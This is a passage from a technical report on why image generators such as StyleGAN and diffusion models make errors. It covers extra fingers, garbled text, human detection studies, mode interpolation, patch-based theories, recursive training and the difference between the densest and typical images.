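Face generators sometimes put a second person next to the main face, as the "bizarre companions" in West and Bergstrom's collection show. A likely cause of the companions' distortions is a lack of training data. Developers crop the training photographs around one face, so a second person seldom appears, and the frame usually cuts through the head or shoulder of any who do. The generator learns this cropping from the photographs, but the melted features are approximation errors. Some companions would probably count as alien if they appeared alone, but the convincing portrait beside them makes it clear what the whole image is meant to be.

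Errors in earrings are subtler. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, lists mismatched earrings and glasses frames among the signs of a StyleGAN face in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*. One of his eight examples also has a strange artefact on the shoulder. Each earring may look fine by itself, but the generator has to match the two across the width of a head, and many training portraits show only one earring or none. These are also approximation errors, though mild. Another sign Farid mentions is that the eyes sit at the same two points in every picture, because the developers aligned the training photographs that way.

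Garbled lettering in generated cat images has two causes. The web photographs used to train cat generators include captioned memes, and StyleGAN models trained on them sometimes put bands of bold white shapes above or below the cat. The shapes look like lettering from a distance but spell nothing. The presence of a caption is an inherited error, but its illegibility is an approximation error, because the captions in the training data could be read. A generator can learn the look of lettering from a modest number of examples, but to spell, it would have to learn which letters follow which.

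### Traces that people do not see

Some errors are invisible to people but easy to detect with a computer. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall light and shade to fine ones that carry texture, and its power spectrum lists the strength of each. A generator that enlarges its grids with imperfect filters leaves regularly spaced peaks among the fine patterns. To expose these peaks, Karras and colleagues (2021) averaged the spectra of 70,000 real faces and 70,000 generated ones. StyleGAN3's spectrum closely matched that of the photographs, and was a better match than the spectra of several earlier generators.

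Classifiers can use these traces to identify generated images, but a classifier trained on one generator generally does not work well on others. *On the Robustness and Generalizability of Face Synthesis Detection Methods* (2021) found that none of the tested methods generalised well to unfamiliar image sources without extra training. With only three training images from each new source, one model reached an average accuracy of 96.8 percent. Detectors that do generalise seem to rely on marks left by resizing, which ordinary editing can accidentally remove.

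A faint grid pattern in every generated image would also help explain why Arjovsky and Bottou's newly trained discriminators were perfectly accurate. This pattern is an approximation error, and not at all alien. We therefore can't judge how strange generated images look by how easily a machine detects them.

### Whether people can tell

Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid ran the best-known test of whether people can tell GAN faces from real ones. *Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version. The researchers selected 400 StyleGAN2 faces, varied in gender, age and race. For each, a neural network found the most similar real faces in StyleGAN2's training set, and the researchers chose one match by hand, avoiding busy backgrounds and other people. The 315 online participants read a brief tutorial and then judged 128 faces each, one at a time and without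 a time limit. Half of the faces were real, but the researchers had not told the participants this.

Nightingale and Farid (2022) report in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* that people asked to tell synthesized faces from real ones were right 48.2 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. A second group of 219 people learned about common flaws in synthesized faces beforehand and heard after every face whether they had been right. They were right 59.0 percent of the time.

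StyleGAN3's faces were at least as convincing. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people 80 of them mixed with 80 real ones. Participants with ordinary ability labelled only about 30 percent of the synthetic faces as not real, while super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces, labelled 41 percent. Five minutes of training improved both groups by a similar amount and brought the super-recognisers above chance. The training used faces with visible errors, including one with a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth and one with three incisors, so the newer generator still made such mistakes.

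Faces from newer kinds of generator are still hard to identify as synthetic. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a later study in which 169 people sorted real, GAN and diffusion faces with 58.4 percent accuracy and found the diffusion faces less realistic than the older GAN ones. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that participants recognised faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic only about 20 percent of the time.

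All of this supports Grace's view of the typical face, but the GAN tests provide little evidence about rare failures because researchers chose the pictures. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) reused the 400 StyleGAN2 faces and notes that someone had screened the images by hand to remove obvious signs of synthesis. Gray and colleagues used only faces with nobody else in the frame and no hats, glasses or hands in the way, which excluded errors in companions and mismatched glasses frames. The experiments show that StyleGAN can make faces that pass for real, but not how many of its faces would pass without this selection.

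### Truncation and what the galleries leave out

Even pictures that nobody picked may be tamer than the model's full output. StyleGAN first converts the random latent into a second vector, w, which then controls the picture. Truncation moves that vector towards the average one, w̄, before the network draws anything:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

When ψ is 1, the vectors don't change. At 0.5, each vector moves halfway to the average, and at 0, each becomes the average. Smaller values give more typical faces with less variety. Ivory and Nightingale say that faces near the centre tend to be more symmetrical and have fewer artefacts, while distant ones can be atypical.

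Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the training data, and recall is the share of the training data that the generator can produce. Truncation raises precision but lowers recall. In their 2019 paper, Karras and colleagues reported a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.49 for StyleGAN2 on faces. The other 31 percent of generated faces are not all visibly wrong, because resemblance is measured with a trained classifier, which may be sensitive to differences that people would never notice.

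The same paper includes a gallery of StyleGAN2 samples labelled "uncurated". Nobody selected the samples, but they were generated with truncation (ψ = 0.5), so a reader who takes the label to mean ordinary output will underestimate how often the model fails. The StyleGAN3 paper is more informative because its uncurated galleries use no truncation. It reports that it found nothing surprising in the faces, though a gallery is far too small to reveal a one-in-a-thousand failure.

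A much larger sample comes from psychology. *Capturing variability in children's faces* generated 50,000 StyleGAN2 faces with ψ at 0.75 to find pictures of children. It reports that all the faces appeared realistic, apart from occasional misshapen earrings and other distorted elements. The paper does not say that anyone examined every face closely, but if someone did and none was alien, the rate of alien faces is probably below six in 100,000. That limit is far tighter than Grace's eight faces could give, though it applies only to truncated output.

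Generators do worse on subjects more varied than faces. Karras and colleagues compared two generators trained on cat photographs, sampling both without truncation. Both had the same score on the usual measure of image quality and nearly identical precision and recall, but one produced cat-shaped objects more often. The researchers suspect the measures did not reflect this difference because the classifiers they rely on respond more to texture than to shape. A picture with convincing fur but no recognisable cat would be an approximation error, and many viewers would find it alien.

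They also noticed that the worst pictures came from regions of latent space where a small step changes the image a lot. They suggest that, as the discriminator penalises broken images, training stretches the regions that yield good pictures and squeezes the bad ones into narrow regions. A continuous generator cannot easily remove these narrow regions, but it can make them so thin that random latents rarely land there.

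The most extreme case comes from the hobbyists in the gwern.net essay, who in 2020 trained StyleGAN2 on about 110 million images, mixing faces, anime drawings and photographs of every kind. Training ran smoothly, but the model was poorly suited to such varied data, and according to the essay its output was mostly "suggestive blobs". A person could seldom have said what the images were meant to show. The blobs were approximation errors from ordinary sampling, without any search for high scores.

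## The errors of diffusion generators

A diffusion model has no discriminator, so its errors cannot come from a discriminator's quirks. Its best-known error is the hand with too many fingers. Researchers have two main explanations for such pictures, and both start from the difference between the score function the network should learn and the one it learns.

### Samples that land between clusters

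In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues began with data simple enough that they could write down the exact score. They drew 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a small diffusion model on these numbers and generated 100 million samples. Some landed in the gaps between the curves, where there was no training data. The researchers call these approximation errors hallucinations, and the process that produces them mode interpolation, a mode being a cluster of data.

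The score changes very abruptly between clusters. Suppose two equally common clusters sit at −m and m, and each has standard deviation s once the noise is included. Differentiating the log density gives

score(x) = (m · tanh(mx/s²) − x) / s²

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, and here most of the rise happens within about s²/m of the midpoint. For clusters one unit apart with s = 0.05, the score rises from about −190 at 0.01 below the midpoint to about 190 at 0.01 above it. The exact score therefore pushes almost any sample in the gap strongly towards the nearer cluster.

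Midway between the clusters, the trained network's score has a much gentler slope than the exact score. The network also has few training examples to learn from there, because the midpoint is ten standard deviations from either cluster and lightly noised examples almost never fall near it. If a sample is still in the gap when the noise is almost gone, the network's score is too weak to move it out. When Aithal and colleagues sampled with the exact score instead, no samples landed between the clusters.

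The theorems about the data surface are weak here, because the pulls toward two separate pieces of data cancel halfway between them.

A second experiment used 25 clusters in a square grid, with 100,000 training points. Stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. When the researchers rotated the grid by 45 degrees, no strays appeared along the horizontal lines, which now joined diagonal neighbours.

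The share of strays fell as Aithal and colleagues increased the training set from 25,000 to 500,000 numbers. It also fell when they used more sampling steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, fewer samples landed in the wider gap. A variational diffusion model, a related design, produced far fewer strays, especially with more data, but did not eliminate them.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* by making the learned score smoother. They penalised large network weights in one experiment and used less training data in another, and both changes produced more strays. Without these changes, about 5 samples in 100,000 were strays on a three-cluster dataset like Aithal's, and about 12 in 1,000 on a 25-cluster grid.

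They also proved a lower limit on the model's density at a point x outside the data:

model density at x ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

Here δ is the distance from x to the nearest region where data are dense, and C is the model's lowest density at that region's edge. S is the maximum size of the learned score, and L is its maximum rate of change. A smoother score has a smaller L, so the model must leave more density outside the data. This lower bound falls as δ grows, which fits the finding that stray samples are more common in narrow gaps. However, it guarantees only that some errors occur and does not limit how many of them are far from the data.

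### Extra squares and extra fingers

Aithal and colleagues next trained a model on 5,000 black-and-white pictures, each divided into three columns. The first column could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5 percent of the generated ones did.

The model drew whole extra shapes, whereas averaging two training pictures would have produced shapes at half strength, so this is a less literal kind of interpolation. Aithal and colleagues argue that it happens in the network's internal representation. They recorded the activity of the network's narrowest layer for many pictures and plotted it in two dimensions. Pictures with two squares, one high and one low, fell between those with a single high square and those with a single low one. Such plots distort distances, so this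 evidence is only suggestive.

For the hands experiment, the researchers took 5,000 photographs from a collection showing the hands of 190 people against a white background, shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels and trained a larger model on them. Some of the hands it generated lacked fingers, and others had six to eight. The researchers had thought the model might produce blurred hands, but even the malformed ones were clear.

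The result weakens one conclusion from the GAN evidence, that Grace's claim holds for components present in every training example. Every hand in this collection has exactly five fingers, and the model still left some out. The difference may arise because fingers repeat. A face has one nose, in the middle, but a finger looks much like the one beside it, so a hand with four fingers can look right in almost every part.

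Aithal and colleagues found that they could catch many of these errors during sampling. At every step, the network's prediction of the noise implies a prediction of the finished image. This predicted image stabilizes for a valid sample but keeps changing for an invalid one. The researchers measured its variance over a chosen range of steps and discarded samples with high variance. On the synthetic datasets, this removed over 95 percent of the invalid samples and kept about 96 percent of the valid ones.

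The test did less well on hands. The researchers labelled 128 generated hands, of which 88 had five fingers and 40 had too many or too few. The test could remove 80 percent of the bad hands while keeping 81 percent of the good ones, which would lower the share of bad hands in this set from 31 percent to about 10. The test also requires choosing the right steps for each dataset. For the three bell curves these were the last 15, but for the shapes they came much earlier, between steps 850 and 700 on a count that runs down from 1,000 to 0.

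### Right in every patch, wrong as a whole

The second explanation concerns how much of a picture the network can use at once. The exact score of the training set yields only copies, so any new picture must come from an error in the score. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) asked which errors would produce sensible new pictures in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. They focused on convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. Such a network can use only a limited window around a pixel to compute its output there, and it must treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears, except near the edges.

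The best possible denoiser with these limits has an exact formula. For each pixel, it compares the window W around that pixel in the noised image y with every window u of the same size in the training images. Each training window gets a weight

w(u) ∝ exp(−‖y_W − √a · u‖² / (2(1 − a)))

where a is the same measure of noise level as in the denoising loss. The guess for the clean pixel is the weighted average of the training windows' centre pixels. Computing it requires no training, apart from choosing the window size for each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli calibrated to trained networks.

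As the noise fades, the weight concentrates on the best-matching training patch. Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if the process settles, every pixel of the finished picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. Pixels far apart may come from different training images, so the picture is a mosaic of patches that fit with their neighbours.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses 3-by-3-pixel windows. Sampling with the exact score would return one of these two images. The formula can return any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3-by-3 square around it, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size.

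Trained networks use large windows early in sampling and small ones late. In the networks that Kamb and Ganguli measured, the late windows were less than about 5 pixels wide. At that stage, one part of a picture can turn into a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves there are elsewhere. Models trained on small grey pictures of clothing produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. The formula made the same mistakes when given the same starting noise.

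Agreement was measured with r², which is 1 when the formula predicts every pixel value perfectly. The median was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset. All the datasets contained small pictures: handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces at 32 by 32 pixels. One of the two networks made better-structured faces than the formula did, and the formula matched that network only when it was allowed to use each pixel's exact position.

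Two of their results come closer to alien failure than the extra sleeves do. First, they trained networks on digits with the image edges joined, so that the left edge continued into the right. Without edges to fix positions, the networks and the formula both produced pictures that looked more like texture and less like digits.

Second, they tested a CIFAR-10 network with attention layers, which let distant parts of the picture influence one another. The formula's median r² was 0.77 on this network, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only memorises. The network often seemed to turn the formula's mosaic into a recognisable object, but some of its pictures were as incoherent as the mosaic itself. A picture that is plausible in each small patch but shows no identifiable thing is much closer to an alien failure than a six-fingered hand is. The pictures were tiny and the model was small, and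 Kamb and Ganguli do not report what share of the pictures were incoherent.

### Disputes over the two explanations

In later work, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) agree that denoising is local, but argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the locality comes from the images rather than from convolution. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so they are the most useful for denoising. The best denoiser that uses only weighted sums of pixels, with no convolutional network, is local in much the same way. On specialised datasets, the pattern of locality is drastically different. If they are right, replacing convolution with another design will not by itself fix errors caused by locality.

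Other results are consistent with this. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* notes that models with different architectures tend to make similar images when trained on the same data. This includes networks with attention, which need not treat every position in an image alike.

In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) compared pictures from several formulas with those a stronger CIFAR-10 network made from the same starting noise. Kamb and Ganguli's formula had an r² of 0.66. A plain linear filter, which uses only the average picture and the correlations between pixels, had 0.72, and a second neural network had 0.93. Niedoba and colleagues tuned their own patch formula to reach 0.76, but its pictures still lacked global coherence.

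The patch theory therefore explains small convolutional networks well and stronger models only partly. The linear filter's score also shows that r² can be misleading. Most of the variation in pixel values comes from broad areas of light and dark, so a method can predict these well without predicting the number of fingers. The three-legged trousers are better evidence than the averages, because in that case the formula predicted particular mistakes from particular noise.

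The theory may apply more widely. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar patch-matching rule for models whose noise replaces pixel values with random symbols. In that rule, the weight of a training patch depends on how many of its entries differ from those of the noisy patch.

The evidence for mode interpolation is weaker for extra fingers than for numbers on a line. Aithal and colleagues argued by analogy from the extra squares, and did not show that a six-fingered hand lies between two clusters of normal ones. Bhosale and colleagues added some evidence by finding that errors in the score correlated with errors in pictures of hands, with an R² of 0.44. When they changed the training loss to reward a sharper score, the share of malformed hands fell from 23.3 to 5.2 percent with one model, but only from 19.7 to 16.5 percent with another, which removes noise from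 a compressed version of the image.

The two explanations are compatible. A score that depends only on small windows cannot change sharply with the total number of fingers, so locality may be one cause of the smoothness that Aithal and colleagues observed.

Removing all the smoothness would be a mistake. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows that a smoothed score can produce new points along the line on which the training data lie. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that some interpolations are desirable, since users may ask for a mixture of attributes that no training image has. The difficulty is filling only the gaps that real images could fill.

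Several researchers have tried to sharpen the score selectively. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes using the score's second derivatives to find where it needs sharpening. Bhosale and colleagues report that the dynamic guidance method raises precision on ImageNet to 0.75, but its recall is 0.23, so it omits much of the variety in the data. They report that their own method reached a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.51.

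### How far a sixth finger is from a hand

Whether a six-fingered hand is a near miss depends on how you measure its distance from a real photograph. Aithal and Bhosale both count a sample as an error if the data density at that point is below a tiny threshold. By this measure, a sixth finger is as bad as television static, because the training photographs contain neither. In pixel values, though, a sixth finger is a small change and static is a very large one.

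A third measure is whether the picture obeys a rule. Bhosale and colleagues trained models on pictures of chessboards and used a program to check whether each generated position was legal. One model drew illegal positions 71 percent of the time, and another 11.7 percent. In a similar test with pictures of four playing cards, where an error might be a card marked seven with only six symbols, one model failed on 22.4 percent. A person would immediately recognise a board with an extra king as a chessboard, but nobody could continue a game from it.

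In this report, whether a failure is alien depends on whether viewers can still recognise what the picture shows. The six-fingered hand and the illegal chessboard are both recognisable, so they count as near misses. But a medical illustrator needs correct anatomy and a chess player needs a legal position, so for them these pictures fail completely. An error judged mild by its appearance can therefore still make a picture unfit for use.

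### What people notice in public systems

Commercial image generators are much larger than these experimental models. They follow written prompts, and most use guidance or further training on human ratings, so some of their errors may have other causes.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of how people judge diffusion-generated images. A public website showed visitors one image at a time and asked whether it was real. Over the whole experiment, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgements. The main set held 149 photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers had made more than 3,000 images and kept those that did not look generated at first glance.

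Participants correctly identified 76 percent of the generated images and 74 percent of the photographs. These figures leave out 68 generated images and 4 photographs that more than 90 percent of people had judged correctly. Accuracy on generated images rose from 72 percent after a one-second look to 82 percent after twenty seconds. Accuracy was lowest for portraits, at 72.7 percent.

Kamali and colleagues sorted the errors into five categories:

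- Anatomical errors include extra fingers, an overlong neck or bodies that merge.
- Stylistic errors include waxy skin and the look of a film still.
- Functional errors are objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that melts into a jacket.
- Violations of physics include shadows that fall in different directions.
- Sociocultural errors are unlikely scenes, such as swimwear at a funeral.

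They then examined the 218 generated images that fewer than 80 percent of people had identified. Functional errors appeared in 58.7 percent of these, anatomical errors in 51.4 percent and stylistic errors in 39.0 percent. However, when a language model sorted participants' comments, it classified 61 percent as mentioning anatomy and only 21 percent as mentioning objects that could not work. Generated hands may be notorious partly because people look at them closely.

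All the examples in these categories are near misses, but the researchers had picked images that looked real, which would have excluded any alien failures. In a second phase, they therefore made 482 new images from the prompts for 39 of their generated images, without selecting among the results. The original picks were more convincing than 84 percent of the new images. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, people recognised the best of 12 new images as generated 42 percent of the time and the worst 83 percent of the time. Even the worst therefore passed as a photograph with about one viewer in six, which an unrecognisable picture would be unlikely to do. However, that is only one prompt, and 482 images are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in several thousand.

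### Tangled bodies and viral monsters

Some public failures were much worse. After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, users posted pictures of people lying on grass with limbs that were fused, missing or growing from the wrong places. Many users blamed the company for removing nude images from the training data, guessing that this had left the model with fewer examples of whole bodies, but they did not test the idea. Stability AI later admitted that the release had not met its standards.

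A few of these figures were so tangled that they might not have looked like attempts at a person if cut out of the picture, though the grass, clothes and skin around them made the subject obvious. They are the strongest candidates for alien failure among well-known diffusion images. But people posted them because they were grotesque, so we can't work out a failure rate from them without knowing how many ordinary pictures the same users threw away.

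"Loab" is even weaker evidence. In September 2022 the artist Steph Maj Swanson published a series of disturbing pictures of a woman with ravaged red cheeks, whom she called Loab. Swanson had used a negative prompt, which steers a model away from a description, to request the opposite of Marlon Brando. This produced a strange logo, and the woman appeared when she requested the opposite of the logo. She then repeatedly combined that picture with others and published a selection of the results, some of them gory. She did not say which model she used. The images tell us little about ordinary sampling, because Swanson deliberately moved away from ordinary prompts and then chose which results to publish. They are also recognisable as pictures of a woman, so they are not alien in the sense used here, though they are horrifying.

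### How often generators erred in 2026

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the most careful recent count of errors in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*. They wrote prompts designed to be difficult, with several people or objects touching or overlapping, and gave them to Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX. They don't report which versions they used. Each participant spent about ten hours inspecting 600 images, and the researchers used the judgements of 23 people.

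Most participants found no defect in 154 of the images, about a quarter. Of these, 136 showed objects or scenes and only 18 showed people or hands, although people and hands made up about half of the prompts. So on hard prompts, roughly 6 percent of the pictures of people and hands were free of noticeable defects.

This is a severe test with a strict standard. A picture could count as defective because it looked like computer graphics. That was the main complaint about Imagen, which still produced the most defect-free images. Midjourney's pictures looked more realistic but often had faults in the details. All three generators would presumably do much better on simple prompts.

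Other studies have found similar kinds of error. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that garbled text and faulty geometry were the two most common errors that each model it tested introduced on its own. The models included the two leaders, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2. Over 48 prompts, FLUX.2 had 19 cases of garbled text, 16 of faulty geometry, 8 of the wrong number of objects and 7 of broken physics. The local-patch theory would lead us to expect miscounting, but nobody has shown that it has the same cause in these much larger systems.

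Hands remain the main weakness in pictures of people. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compared the labels in five collections of flawed images and found that hand errors dominated. In one collection, 63 percent of the images had an abnormal hand and 8 percent an abnormal foot. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) reports that the obvious flaws it kept for its test were mostly in hands and limbs. Of the generators it drew on, Imagen 4 produced the fewest obvious structural defects.

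*MagicMirror* (2025) labelled 343,269 generated images and found flaws in 169,501, about half. Of the flawed images, 61.5 percent had abnormal human anatomy. Proportions in such collections depend on which models and prompts the collectors chose, so they are not error rates for current generators.

Benchmarks also tend not to measure how bad an error is. *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test with 500 prompts, divided equally between basic anatomy, gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and whole bodies. An AI judge, which agrees with people 82 percent of the time, fails an image if it detects any anatomical flaw. The error rate is the share of images that fail, so a bent fingernail counts as much as a missing head.

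There is good evidence that visible errors were still common in 2026 on difficult prompts, and that most involved a recognisable hand, word or object. These studies did not count unrecognisable pictures separately, so there is no comparable figure for alien failures.

### Training on generated images

Mild errors in one model could become worse if developers train the next model on its output. Aithal and colleagues tested this with the 25-cluster grid. They trained a model, drew 100,000 samples, trained a new model on those samples alone and repeated the process. Stray samples between clusters became training data, so the next model put more samples in the gaps. Although no single step moved a sample far, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one by the twentieth generation.

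The same thing happened with the shapes. The first model repeated a shape in about 5 percent of its pictures, and Aithal and colleagues report that this share grew exponentially in later models.

Discarding bad samples before each round slowed the decline. With the shapes, the variance test could remove 95 percent of the bad pictures while keeping 95 percent of the good ones. If 5 percent are bad at first, about 0.3 percent of the next training set will be bad, and the next model will add new errors. Filtering by variance worked better than discarding samples at random on all three datasets tested, the third being handwritten digits.

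With a good enough filter, recursive training can even reduce errors. Bhosale and colleagues trained a model on 90,000 pictures of playing cards, using their sharpened training loss. In each round the model generated 15,000 more pictures, a program removed every one with an error, and the rest joined the training set for a new model. The error rate fell from 7.98 percent in the first round to 1.07 percent in the sixth. Unlike in the shapes experiment, the original pictures stayed in the training set and the program could check cards against exact templates, which no existing program can do for photographs of people.

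The gwern.net essay *Model Collapse Won't Happen* argues that public image generators are in little danger of collapse. People choose which generated pictures to post and often label the failures, so the images that reach the web are already filtered. The essay adds that a later model can learn a consistent error as a style. A model can learn that Salvador Dalí painted melting watches without drawing every watch that way, and it could likewise learn that one older generator drew melted hands.

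This second argument works only if something, such as a caption, a watermark or a texture, distinguishes the two kinds of picture and the prompt specifies the right kind. The model trained on shapes had neither captions nor prompts. It sampled from everything in its training set, so any repeated shapes there reappeared in its output. Text-to-image systems have both, but the essay gives no experiment that measures how well they separate the two kinds. Its first argument also depends on what people notice. Kamali's participants commented on anatomy far more often than on objects that could not work, so human filtering would probably remove six-fingered hands from the web sooner than slack guitar strings.

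## What a generator's most probable image looks like

Nearly all the errors described so far appeared in sampled images. The commenter who replied to Soares instead set the latent to zero, looking for the single most probable face. StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small training sets, produced an ordinary face. This is a real result about StyleGAN, but it probably does not show the generator's most probable image.

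### The face at zero

The face could have come from either of StyleGAN's two vectors, the raw 512-number latent z or the intermediate w. The commenter described setting the "Gaussian latents" to zero, which suggests z, but gave no code.

StyleGAN rescales z before using it. The code from NVIDIA, where Karras and colleagues developed StyleGAN, divides z by

√(mean of zᵢ² + 10⁻⁸)

This gives practically every latent the same length, √512 or about 22.6. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (Wulff and Torralba, 2020) therefore describes the latent as a uniform draw from the surface of a sphere. The density is the same everywhere on that surface, so StyleGAN has no most probable raw latent. A vector of zeros stays at zero, because the small constant prevents division by zero. It is at the centre of the sphere, about 22.6 away from every latent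 used in training.

If the commenter zeroed z, the picture shows how StyleGAN handles an input from outside its training range. The fact that a face came out is mildly reassuring, since unusual inputs can produce something other than a face. Wulff and Torralba mention that a StyleGAN trained on faces can generate a car if a search picks a separate w for each scale of the picture.

The commenter may instead have used the average intermediate vector w̄, the point towards which truncation moves. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, report that w̄ gives "a sort of an average face". This face looked similar in every network they trained, and moving towards w̄ never seemed to cause artefacts. We would expect w̄ to give an ordinary face, but an average is not necessarily the densest point.

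Wulff and Torralba found that the values of w follow a very irregular distribution. The last operation that produces w multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, and the values before that operation fit a bell curve well. Squeezing the negative numbers into a fifth of their range makes them five times as dense. So if a number averages slightly above zero before the operation, its density peaks just below zero afterwards. The densest point moves, although the generator still makes exactly the same faces.

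The average also looks good partly because the training photographs are so alike, each showing one face in a standard position. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) found the overall average less suitable for paintings. It proposed using a separate average for each kind of painting, such as flower paintings, to make a high-quality image more likely.

StyleGAN also adds Gaussian noise at every layer to place individual hairs and pores, a random input that the 2022 discussion left out. The setting of all the random inputs with the highest probability density has this noise at zero too, and Karras and colleagues report that removing the noise gives pictures a featureless, "painterly" look.

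In a diffusion model, the latent is the starting noise, which has as many numbers as the picture. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) notes an earlier finding that scaling this noise changes the amount of detail in the image, so setting it to zero may affect the detail as well as select an average face.

### Why samples miss the densest point

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but more than 10²⁹⁰ sequences have 600 heads and only one has 1,000. The number of heads is therefore almost always near 600. Sequences with about 600 heads make up the typical set, which contains almost every sample but not the most probable sequence.

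Bell curves behave in the same way when there are many of them. For a latent z with n independent numbers, the log density is

ln φ(z) = −‖z‖²/2 − (n/2) ln 2π

The Gaussian density of the latent vector z is highest at the origin. But the square of each number in z averages 1, so with 512 numbers ‖z‖² is close to 512, and a sample lies about 22.6 from the origin, give or take 0.7. The density at the origin is roughly 10¹¹¹ times the density at a typical sample, yet samples almost never land near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. A ball with half the typical radius has 1/2⁵¹² of the volume, and the chance that a sample falls inside it is below one in 10⁷⁰.

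StyleGAN's rescaling therefore moves ordinary latents very little. They would have been close to the sphere anyway.

### From latents to pixels

Even for a GAN that does not rescale its latent, the densest latent need not give the densest image. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, calculated image densities with a version of the change-of-variables formula. If each image comes from only one latent, the model's density at x = G(z) is

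q(x) = φ(z) / √det(JᵀJ)

J is the table of derivatives that shows how much each pixel changes when each latent number changes slightly. The square root is the factor by which the generator enlarges a tiny block of latent space around z. Where the generator stretches latent space, it spreads the same probability over more images, so the density falls.

Suppose a generator has a single latent number, z. At z = 0, where φ is 0.399, a small step in z changes the image by ten times the size of the step, so the image's density is 0.399/10, or 0.0399. At z = 2, where φ is 0.054, the same step changes the image by a tenth of its size, so the image's density is 0.054/0.1, or 0.54. The latent at z = 2 is about a seventh as dense as the one at z = 0, but its image is over thirteen times as dense.

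Modest differences in stretching add up across 512 latent numbers. If the generator stretches each direction 1.65 times as much at the origin as at a typical latent, the difference cancels the origin's entire advantage of 256 nats.

Krusinga and colleagues applied the formula to small GANs with 100 latent numbers. They generated many images, computed each one's density and trained a second network to predict density from the image alone. With a GAN trained on handwritten digits, the digits with the highest density were all simple 1s. This was still true when the researchers left every 1 out of the training set. With a GAN trained on CIFAR-10's photographs, the second network predicted higher densities for handwritten 1s than for most of the photographs.

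That last result depends on the second network's estimates, because a GAN strictly assigns zero density to any image it cannot produce. Low density was a better guide to image quality, since the lowest-density images among 50,000 generated samples were extremely irregular.

### The high-density sampler

Diffusion models allow a more direct search. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that looks for unusually dense images. It works in two stages:

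1. Starting from pure noise, it samples normally until the picture reaches a chosen noise level.
2. It then removes the remaining noise without adding any fresh noise between steps.

Neither the high-density sampler nor ordinary deterministic samplers add fresh noise. Ordinary deterministic samplers compensate by halving the score term. The high-density sampler keeps the full term, which moves the image into regions of higher probability density than samples normally reach.

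If the data followed a bell curve, the second stage would end almost exactly at the densest image that could have produced the half-noised picture, but for real photographs this is an approximation. Karczewski and colleagues also derived an equation that tracks the exact densest image under certain conditions. Each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as evaluating the score for CIFAR-10 images, and about 400,000 times as much for images of 256 by 256 pixels. The sampler's images are therefore very dense, but probably not the densest possible.

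On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared each high-density image with 512 ordinary completions of the same half-noised picture, and none of the completions was denser at any noise level they tried. For a model trained on FFHQ-256, a lower-resolution version of StyleGAN's face photographs, ordinary samples averaged a negative log-likelihood of 1.01 bits per colour value, while high-density samples reached −4.01. (Negative values are possible because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.) Over the 196,608 colour values in a picture, the difference is about 987,000 bits, so the high-density faces were typically denser by a factor of around 2 to the power of 987,000.

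They did not look like photographs. What they looked like depended on the noise level at which the second stage began:

- From high noise, the sampler tended to produce blank images.
- From moderate noise, it produced cartoon-like drawings.
- From low noise, it produced blurry images.

A plausible reason is that the half-noised picture determines less of the final image when there is more noise. The search removes only fine detail at low noise because the face is already determined, but it removes the face as well at high noise, when almost everything is still undetermined.

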